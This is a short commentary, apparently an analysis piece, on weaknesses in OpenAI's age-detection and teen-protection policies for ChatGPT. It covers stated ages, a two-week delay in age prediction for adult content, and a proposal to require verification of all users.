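OpenAI's reason for distrusting a stated age is only partly convincing. Someone who writes "I'm 13" may be inventing a character or typing a question for their child, so one such sentence shouldn't override all other evidence of the user's age. But OpenAI believes people who give their age as 13 when they register, and it has as much reason to believe a user who says so repeatedly in chats about middle school. It could at least apply the full teen protections while it decides whether to believe them.

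OpenAI could easily have handled a two-week delay in age prediction for "Naughty chats" by keeping the setting off until the prediction was ready. Adults would only have had to wait two weeks for erotica, and teenagers who open a new account whenever the old one is restricted would have had to wait each time. An ordinary chatbot has to answer on the first day, when OpenAI knows least about the user, so a minor with a false birth date can spend up to two weeks with the weaker protections.

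The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to keep known teenagers off ChatGPT until it fixes the faults, and to treat all users as minors unless it has verified that they are adults. That would close this gap, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to show their face or an identity document for any use of ChatGPT, including help with a recipe or a spreadsheet. OpenAI never settled whether to require the same of users who wanted erotica.
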